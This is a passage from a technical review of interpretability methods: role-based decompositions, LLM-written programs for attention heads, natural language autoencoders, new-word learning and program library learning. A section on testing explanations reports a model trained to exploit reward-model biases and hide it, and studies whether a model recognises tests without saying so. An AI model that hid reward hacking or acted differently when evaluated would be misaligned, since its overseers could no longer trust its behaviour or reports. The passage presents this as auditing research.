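The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role, which produces a grid. *W* and *b* turn the sum of the grids into an ordinary activation. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the grid has one column for each role:

| Sentence | Plain sum | Subject column | Object column |
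|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

A feature dictionary can express the same thing with separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The formula is also a sum, but each term is a product of two reusable parts. With 300 nouns and five positions in a list, a dictionary needs 1,500 entries, while the formula needs 305 vectors and one shared rule. The formula would also shorten the description of the previous-token head from the first section, which would need only one role for "previous token".

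McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They then replaced the network's encoding of the list with the formula's output and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer. They tried five sets of roles on four kinds of network. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other. When all letters had the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, the method did badly.

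More parameters do not explain the success, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles and did worse than position from both ends, which had 21.

The researchers found similar structure in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. By editing an activation, they could make a model treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. They also fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never a subject, and the formula still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was one. This result is the best evidence against a flat list of entries, because if "scientist as subject" were an independent direction, it could not be predicted from the other sentences.

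The method has limits that an SAE does not. A person has to propose the roles, so it can test a hypothesis about structure but not discover one. A successful fit shows that the formula contains everything the network needs, but the formula may contain more. For example, roles that record position from both ends can fit a network that encodes position only from the left. McCoy and colleagues also describe the finished activation without claiming that the network produces it by multiplying fillers by roles.

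### The strong feature hypothesis and the pragmatic defence

Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and then check safety properties, such as whether the model would ever lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this plan seems to assume there is a single, objective way to divide a network into features. The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, whose critique they cite, calls the underlying view the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes consists of operations on features stored as directions, and that people can understand each feature in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough dictionary would fully describe the model.

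Smith accepts that networks store many features as directions but rejects the claim that they store all features this way. One objection concerns variables that have meaning only inside a procedure. A loop counter, for example, records how many times a step has run. It corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs on which it equals 3 would probably not work out what it was. Researchers usually label dictionary entries in this way, by looking at the texts that activate them.

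Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can act on knowledge it does not store as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a search through thousands of positions, and no single variable contains the reason for that preference. A complete list of stored features could therefore leave out the explanation of a choice, and a goal might likewise have no feature direction of its own. However, AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code outside its neural network, so the example does not show that language models work this way.

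Even when a feature dictionary includes a feature for Arabic, saying that the model uses it to recognise Arabic does not explain how the model does so. The feature might respond to the alphabet alone or to grammar as well, and researchers could tell which only by examining the computation that feeds into it.

Defenders of dictionaries can accept these limits and still argue that dictionaries are useful. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues say that SAEs may be useful even if they never find canonical units. The line-break study supports this view. Its ten dictionary entries were neither the shortest description nor the whole mechanism, but they led researchers to a curve they had failed to find by other means. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also support it, because the entries that matter most to the model's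 predictions are the most likely to reappear.

This defence applies when a person can check what the dictionary suggests. If an entry points to a mechanism, an intervention can confirm or refute it, and a false lead only wastes time. The defence does not apply to the original plan of ruling something out by listing every feature, because dictionaries are incomplete. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to train dictionaries of several sizes and use whichever suits the task. That works when the task has a score, such as accuracy at predicting a known label, but someone looking for an unknown mechanism has no score to guide the choice.

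## Explaining language models in Python and in English

A feature dictionary can only add directions together, and RASP can only express operations that a transformer can carry out. Python and English have neither restriction. A Python program could reproduce any part of a network exactly, if only by including a copy of its parameters, and English can describe anything people can put into words. In 2026, researchers used both languages to explain parts of language models. These languages may express the right explanation, but researchers still have to find it and distinguish it from wrong ones.

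### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes and colleagues had a language model write a program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. They followed the same steps for every head:

1. Record the head's attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories.
2. Select the largest 2.5% of the weights and summarise them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
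3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, for a Python function that takes a sentence and returns attention weights.
4. Compare the function's weights with the real ones, show Claude the best and worst examples, and ask for one revision.
5. Keep whichever version does better on text held out of the search.

All the programs together cost about $150. To score one, the researchers compared the head's weights *A* with the program's weights *Â*:

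overlap = Σ min(*A*, *Â*) / Σ max(*A*, *Â*)

Suppose a head gives the first three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives the first token all the weight. If we compare the two weights for each token, the smaller ones add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. This measure is strict, since an overlap of 69% means the program puts about 82% of the attention in the right place.

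With the best program for each head, the mean overlap was 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama. An appendix gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%, without explaining the difference. The programs fitted BERT much less well. Its tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens, which allows more complicated patterns.

For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. These percentages exaggerate the failure of the search, because if hundreds of heads do nearly the same thing, the best program for one of them will usually come from another. The size of the improvement is more informative. Programs written for each head had a mean overlap of 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, and choosing from the whole collection raised these figures by 15 and 39 percentage points. The reuse suggests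 that a modest library of shared programs could cover many heads.

Human vocabulary still shaped the search when the explanations were written in Python. Hayes and colleagues suggested familiar patterns to Claude and gave it access to spaCy and NLTK, two software libraries for analysing grammar. A program can use the grammatical categories in these libraries without defining them. If a head tracked a property that linguists have never named, Claude would have had to define it from scratch.

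#### Replacing heads with programs

A program can match a head's attention on most tokens and still miss the few that matter. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced heads' attention weights with the programs' weights as the model ran, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured the effect on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a quarter of the heads replaced in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. When they inserted programs for a different type of head instead, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

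This comparison makes the programs look better than they are, because many of the best-fitted heads attend mostly to the first token. A head that attends only to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, copies the same information to every position, so deleting it often changes little. Replacing it with the wrong program can do more damage than deleting it, because the program copies information that the head would not normally copy.

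Deletion is therefore the fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two had indistinguishable effects on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy, and they conclude that their method can almost completely capture what those heads do. The results cannot support this conclusion for GPT-2 or TinyLlama, because deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were missing. The programs could therefore have been wrong about those heads without affecting accuracy.

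Attention sinks also make the overlap scores harder to interpret. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with uniform attention, random tokens and a random column, but not with a program that always attends to the first token. That comparison would show how much of the 69–79% comes from one simple pattern. Hayes and colleagues suggest that overlap rises with model size because heads in larger models are more specialised, but it could also rise because more of those heads are attention sinks.

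Even a perfect overlap between the program's predictions and the head's attention would leave part of the mechanism unexplained. The program takes the sentence as input, while the head receives only the activations that earlier layers have produced. The program can therefore predict where the head attends without describing how the head computes it. A D-RASP program does describe that computation, because it comes from the network's parameters.

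### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the feature dictionary with English text. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a list of feature strengths, then reconstructs the activation from that list. A natural language autoencoder uses a few short paragraphs instead of the list, and it does both conversions with two copies of the language model under study.

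The first copy is the verbaliser. Researchers insert an activation *h* into its prompt, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy is the reconstructor, which includes only the layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives *z* and returns an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training minimises the squared error:

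loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small reconstruction error.

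#### Where the English comes from

The loss does not require *z* to be readable or true, so the two copies could learn a private code. In some early experiments they did, and the descriptions turned into garbled text while the variance explained continued to rise.

The first of two training choices that keep the text in English is a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

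The second choice is a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbaliser's word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. By the end of training, the variance explained was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The descriptions still had the style of the original summaries, with short paragraphs and bold headings.

The warm start also affects what the descriptions claim. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with the open language model Qwen2.5-7B that used entirely implausible statements for the warm start. The finished autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as one with a normal warm start, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

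Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. This suggests that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text rather than on particular wording. But a reconstructor can also learn which activations go with the ordinary meaning of a false statement.

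#### Editing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

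They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrot" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference between the two to the model's real activation:

new activation = *h* + strength × (*ĥ*_edited − *ĥ*_original)

With a large enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the plan.

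A second edit changed the model's answers without naming the desired output. When Opus 4.6 received instructions that rewarded even numbers and was then asked for an odd one, it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The edit did more than make a particular word more likely, although the researchers note that the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

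#### False details

The descriptions also contain invented facts. One description of a text about Korean history referred to a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and treating each specific claim with suspicion.

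In the original experiments, more training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims about the text roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that the rate rose.

Reconstruction error is also weak evidence of whether an individual claim is true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to use on a single text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined descriptions claim by claim and found that reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

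### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that false claims survive because reconstruction measures whether a description identifies an activation, not whether every claim in it is true. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would have little effect on the score.

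Reconstructing an activation can support a claim about which activation it is, but a claim about what the activation does needs an intervention that could prove it wrong. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two kinds of claim separately and marking the second as a hypothesis until someone has tested it.

In the rhyme experiment, editing the description changed what the model wrote, which seems to answer this objection. Šekrst and Geld reply that the word "mouse" directed the reconstructor to a different activation, and that the researchers learned what that activation did only by adding it to the model and observing the output, not from the reconstruction score. In their view, the number experiment similarly showed that the activation affects the choice of number, but the activation might represent the instructions in the prompt rather than a belief about what the model will gain.

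Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree about the score. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

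In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492, but the model ignored that result and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph, which traces how dictionary features affect an output, supported this account. The English descriptions gave the researchers a hypothesis to test, as the dictionary features did in the line-break study.

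A description may also be true without revealing anything about the model's computation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) proposes a test for this. One model tries to recover the input text from an activation, and a second model answers questions about the recovered text without receiving the activation. If the second model does as well as a verbaliser, the verbaliser may only be describing the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their evaluations.

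Information can also be present in an activation without being necessary for the model's answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found 15 dictionary entries in GPT-2 Small that responded strongly to particular names. Deleting all 15 at once left the model 98% accurate at naming the recipient in a sentence. A description that mentioned those names would have been correct but a poor guide to what the model needed.

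### New words for machine concepts

A verbaliser trained on summaries in English will describe an activation with words that people already use. Hewitt and colleagues propose adding new words. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and if a general concept lay behind it, people still have no name for that concept.

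Hewitt and colleagues object to relying on long descriptions because people cannot easily build on them. English has the word "house", so speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" without explaining each time what a house is. Naming intermediate results kept the description of parity short in the same way. They also think a useful word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. A complete description of a network's circuits would not apply often enough, and a summary of its test scores would not be informative enough.

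The method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Researchers write prompts that contain the word, pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust only the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. None of the responses from Google's Gemma model were the requested length without the new word, but many were with it. Another new word stood for diversity. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when guessing a whole number from 1 to 9. It found a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses only about 20% of the time, while random guessing would find it within ten guesses 69% of the time. Adding the word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

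These two experiments teach a human concept to a machine. Only the third goes from machine to human. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a new word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for "extremely" good ones in this new sense, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not" good ones. The responses suggested that Gemma gives high scores to effusive language and low scores to refusals.

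#### Asking a model what a new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went further by asking a model to define words it had learned in this way. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. To test a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. This meets Šekrst and Geld's demand for a test that a false explanation can fail.

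The table shows what percentage of the difference between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each kind of prompt reproduced. A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
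| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long definitions usually worked well, so English could express most of what these words did. The exception was the frequent use of "like". That concept is easy to define in a few words, but the procedure did not produce such a definition. A failed definition is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no short description in English.

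Some synonyms worked for reasons people would not guess. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym. A description that would mislead a person can therefore pass a behavioural test because the model responds to it.

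Their most unusual concept was "more probable according to Gemini", which has no ordinary word. A new word for it produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. The new word also worked, though less reliably, when combined with words for short answers and answers containing numbers.

These results show that a new word can give people control over a concept that is awkward to describe, but not that the method can discover an unknown concept inside a network, because the researchers chose the examples that defined the word in every experiment. The new word is also another list of numbers, so people still have to learn what it means from its effects or from a definition in words they already know.

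### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

New words would help only if people could learn what they mean. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider the possibility of "alien" concepts, which affect a model's computation but which nobody can translate into terms that people understand.

Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are absent or unimportant. It applies to any "intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", and it comes in two forms:

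- **Strong.** Everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence is human-understandable.
- **Weak.** Most important behaviour of such an intelligence is human-understandable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "implicit explanatory knowledge" to refer to their view that a network which generalises to new examples contains an explanation of its own behaviour in its internal computations. They model the complexity class on the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can simulate any other. They hope that something similar holds for understanding, so that one intelligence could understand any other in its class. They do not define these classes, and they explicitly leave arguments for or against the principle to later work. They argue only that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle to be true, because otherwise researchers could understand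 too little.

The principle is compatible with much of what Hewitt and colleagues say. It allows people time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools, and it doesn't limit them to the words they have now. The main difference is that Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, while the strong principle implies that people could always close it.

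Even if the strong principle is true, it doesn't limit how long an explanation might be, so an explanation could exist and still be too long to find or use. The same is true of the translations that the natural latents theorem guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that no method can derive an explanation from the data alone, because every explanation depends on the concepts its reader starts with.

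The best practical evidence for the principle comes from chess. Hewitt and colleagues describe a project in which researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn at least some new concepts from machines. But the researchers looked specifically for teachable concepts, so their success does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

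Evidence against the principle would be just as hard to interpret. If a new word reliably controlled a model but no one found an English definition with the same effect, the concept might be alien, or the search might have failed, as it did for the frequent use of "like".

### Testing explanations when nobody knows the mechanism

Researchers don't have a correct explanation of a large language model to check an interpretability method against, but they can plant a fact in the model and see whether the method finds it.

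Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores responses during training, and hide that it was doing so. It would, for example, add chocolate to recipes. Fraser-Taliente's team asked AI agents to find the cause of this behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found it without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The sparse autoencoders' feature dictionary had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

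This is the most direct evidence that English can express something important that a feature dictionary leaves out. However, the two methods differed in more than language. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had an advantage over the dictionary because its parameters already contained the secret. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits of the model but not their common cause.

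For many safety questions, there is no planted fact to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested when it does not say so. They checked whether references to testing in the descriptions became more common when they should. The references were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use. They also increased when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and decreased when they weakened it. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the references tended to become rarer.

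Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations responds to these changes, but argue that it could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Researchers could separate the two using artificial-looking prompts from real users and realistic prompts from tests. Even then, they would be testing particular alternatives without a direct record of what the model believes.

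Demand for answers to such questions is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models towards work with more immediate uses in safety. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator could take this literally and treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof that a model is safe.

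When researchers don't know the mechanism, they can measure how often an explanation predicts correctly, but not how many mechanisms it has missed. If the best Python program has an overlap of 50%, they also can't easily tell whether the available software has a gap, Claude overlooked a simple program, or the head has several unrelated roles.

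## Learning the primitives instead of choosing them

If no short program fits an attention head, the language may lack a primitive for what the head does. Researchers can guess one and try again, or have a computer build new primitives out of programs it has already found. The second approach is called library learning and comes from program synthesis, a field that tries to write programs automatically from examples. The best-known library learning system is DreamCoder.

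### How DreamCoder works

DreamCoder starts with a few primitives and, usually, 100 to 200 tasks. One task might consist of some unsorted lists and their sorted versions, and a solution is a program that turns each input into the right output. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe three steps that the system repeats:

1. **Solve tasks with the current library.** The system tries candidate programs on each task, starting with the most promising, and keeps up to five that work.
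2. **Compress the solutions.** It looks for fragments that recur across tasks. It adds a fragment to the library as a new primitive if this shortens the total description of the library and the solutions.
3. **Train a network to guide the search.** Half of the training examples are tasks the system has already solved. It invents the other half by assembling random programs from the library and running them to produce new tasks. The network learns to predict which programs solve a task, and its predictions set the order of the candidates in the next round.

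The second step has to find shared structure that a search for repeated text would miss. Suppose one solution doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from every number. If both are written with basic recursion, each program mixes the arithmetic with the steps for moving through the list, which hides the part they share. DreamCoder rewrites both programs in many equivalent ways until a common fragment appears, in this case `map`, a function that applies another function to every item of a list. There are about 10¹⁴ rewritings in this example, which a compact data structure can represent with a million nodes.

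### When a fragment earns a name

DreamCoder's compression rule is a form of description length:

total = bits to define the new primitives + bits to write every program using them

A language with eight primitives needs 3 bits per symbol, because 2³ = 8. Five programs of ten symbols each therefore take 150 bits. If all five contain the same six-symbol fragment, defining a name for it takes 6 × 3 = 18 bits. Each program then shrinks to five symbols, the new name and the four outside the fragment. With nine symbols to choose from, each symbol now takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The five programs take 25 × 3.17 ≈ 79 bits, and the total with the definition is about 97.

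| Programs that contain the fragment | Bits without the name | Bits with the name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 150 | 97 |

Defining a fragment that appears in only one program adds more description length than it removes, so a fragment has to recur to become a primitive. DreamCoder also discards any fragment that is useful for only one task, which stops it from storing the answers to individual tasks as primitives.

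Adding a name means that programs that don't use it take more bits to encode, because every symbol now has one more alternative. A ten-symbol program without the fragment grows from 30 to 31.7 bits. If the collection contained 32 such programs, their extra bits would cancel the saving from the other five. DreamCoder reduces this increase by giving common primitives shorter codes.

The same arithmetic applies to search. With a set of eight symbols, there are at most 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ten-symbol programs. Naming the fragment adds a ninth symbol but shortens a program that contains the fragment to five symbols, so there are at most 9⁵, or 59,049, candidates of that length. If the target does not contain the fragment, it still needs ten symbols, and the number of candidates rises to about 3.5 billion. Wong, Ellis and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions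 and Search Heuristics* (2021) that poorly chosen fragments can make search harder for this reason. DreamCoder's guiding network partly compensates by ruling out unlikely primitives for each task.

### What DreamCoder discovered

In one experiment, DreamCoder received tasks about lists of numbers and built a library of about 20 functions. It first learned a function that keeps only the items that meet a condition, and used it to build one that finds the largest item in a list. It then used that function to build one that finds the *n*th largest. With this, it could write a program of five function calls that sorts a list by taking the largest item, then the second largest, and so on.

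In another experiment, DreamCoder received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Its starting primitives were arithmetic and general list functions such as `map`, with none for vectors or forces. After eight rounds, it had found 93% of the laws. It had also built parts of vector algebra, including inner products, and a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force.

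Ellis and colleagues then removed even the list functions. They gave DreamCoder a minimal set of primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, and 20 exercises of the kind found in introductory courses. It solved all 20 and in doing so rediscovered `fold`, which combines the items of a list into one result, and `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions in terms of these two. The run took five days on 64 processors, and Ellis and colleagues conclude that it is better to start with a richer set of general-purpose primitives.

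To measure what the library contributed, the researchers ran versions of the system without the compression step. They also tried storing whole solutions, rather than shared fragments, as new primitives. The full system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all the tasks that involved drawing pictures or building towers of blocks, while no alternative solved more than 60%.

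Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of vocabulary more directly in *LILO*. They took finished libraries from several systems, including their own, also called LILO, and gave each library to the same search program. Every search had the same time limit and ran without a guiding network trained alongside the library. The table shows the average share of unseen tasks that the search solved.

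| Vocabulary | Editing text | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting primitives | 22% | 29% | 1% |
| DreamCoder's library | 42% | 92% | 31% |
| LILO's library | 64% | 93% | 41% |

### Learned names make programs easier to find, not newly possible

Every program that the search found with these libraries can also be written in the starting language, because each name in a DreamCoder library abbreviates a combination of earlier primitives. Replacing each name with its definition until only starting primitives remain turns the five-call sorting program into one that is 32 calls long and almost unreadable. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the long version would take more than 10⁷² years, whereas DreamCoder found the short one in under ten minutes.

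Library learning can therefore help when a mechanism has only a long description, or when a search overlooks a description, but not when the starting language cannot express the mechanism. For example, a system that starts with AND, OR and NOT could learn a name for exclusive-or. But no library built from C-RASP could express parity for strings of every length, because every program in the library would still be a C-RASP program.

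The choice of starting language therefore matters. Wong and colleagues tested questions about scenes of coloured objects, such as how many metal things would be left if someone removed the blue cylinders. An earlier language designed for questions about such scenes could not express this one because it had no way to describe an imagined scene. Wong and colleagues started with lower-level list functions, which could express it, and let the system build a convenient vocabulary from them.

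A library learner can only compress programs it has found, so its starting primitives must also be good enough to solve some of the training tasks. Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 text-editing tasks and tested it on 108 separate problems. Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of the test problems before training and 79.6% afterwards.

### Faster compression and readable names

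DreamCoder's rewriting step takes too much computation when programs are long. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, a system that avoids most of the rewriting by building candidate fragments from the top down. It might begin with "3 + something", count the places where this pattern occurs, and then fill in the blank. Filling in a blank cannot increase the number of matches, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version of a pattern could shorten the programs. It abandons the pattern if it has already found a fragment that shortens them more.

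On DreamCoder's own tasks, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and usually compressed the programs at least as well. Bowers and colleagues also tested it on sets of 250 longer programs that draw objects or plan buildings. DreamCoder found no fragments in these sets, even after running for hours. Stitch's fragments also shortened programs it had not processed. In the set that draws nuts and bolts, they made the training programs 12.0 times shorter and the unseen ones 11.6 times shorter.

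Stitch gains this speed by comparing how programs are written, so it can miss fragments that do the same thing in different ways. For example, it would not recognise 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 as both doubling a number unless someone added a rule for swapping the factors. Bowers and colleagues show that a few rounds of rewriting the programs before the search can recover much of what it misses.

Compression can also favour a fragment that is too specific. In an example from Wong and colleagues, if most of the solved polygon-drawing tasks have sides of length 3, the best compression may come from a primitive for "polygon with sides of length 3", although a programmer would prefer one that works for any length. Their system, LAPS, uses written descriptions of the tasks, such as "large six gon", to favour primitives that correspond to individual words. With plain search and no descriptions at test time,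 its best library solved 62% of unseen drawing tasks, compared with 41% for DreamCoder's best library and none for the starting primitives.

A preference for English words is reasonable for drawings that people will describe in English. It would be riskier for explaining networks, because it would favour concepts people already have. Hewitt and colleagues proposed new words because they expect networks to use other concepts.

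LILO instead has a language model write candidate programs, compresses them with Stitch, and then has a language model name and briefly describe each new primitive. In the text-editing tasks, for instance, Stitch found the expression "*a* or *e* or *i* or *o* or *u*" in many solutions. The language model named it `vowel_regex`, and the system later defined a consonant as anything that is not a vowel.

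The names affected performance because the language model had to use the library. Without a library, the model solved 76% of the text-editing tasks on average. When Grand and colleagues added primitives with labels such as `fn_42`, the average fell to 53%. Readable names raised it to 63%, and adding a conventional search raised it to 77%. However, the names were sometimes wrong. One drawing function was described as doubling its line length, but it keeps the length constant. The code still ran correctly, so the mistake would mislead only someone who trusted the description.

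### Libraries with almost no reuse

Other systems leave library learning almost entirely to language models. LEGO-Prover builds a library of lemmas, small mathematical results that it can use in later proofs. TroVE builds a library of Python functions for solving word problems. Both papers reported higher accuracy than earlier methods and attributed the gain to reuse.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked how often LEGO-Prover and TroVE reused what they had learned. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in more than one successful proof, and it appeared in two. TroVE finished with 15 functions, and across 3,201 questions its correct solutions reused them three times, once to test whether a number is a perfect square and twice to test whether a number is prime.

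Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then tested whether accuracy would fall without reuse. On a set of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when it could not share lemmas between them. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested. The researchers attribute the systems' reported gains mainly to other features, such as retrying failed steps and taking a majority vote among several answers.

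A lemma could still be useful as a model for a slightly different one. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, looked for this by measuring how much of each lemma remained in the final proofs. LEGO-Prover adapted lemmas from its library, but it tended to use each one for a single problem. LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computation per attempt as a simpler method with no library, or 14 times as much with OpenAI's o3-mini. With equal computation, the simpler method did as well or better.

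These results are compatible with DreamCoder's, because DreamCoder names a fragment only after it has appeared in several solutions, whereas LEGO-Prover stores lemmas that a language model expects to be helpful. The problems may also have offered few chances for reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied and that standard Python libraries already covered what they had in common. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might make better use of a library. Still, anyone who learns primitives for explaining networks should count how often each one is reused, because better accuracy doesn't show that the primitives caused the improvement.

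### Learning parts from a network's parameters

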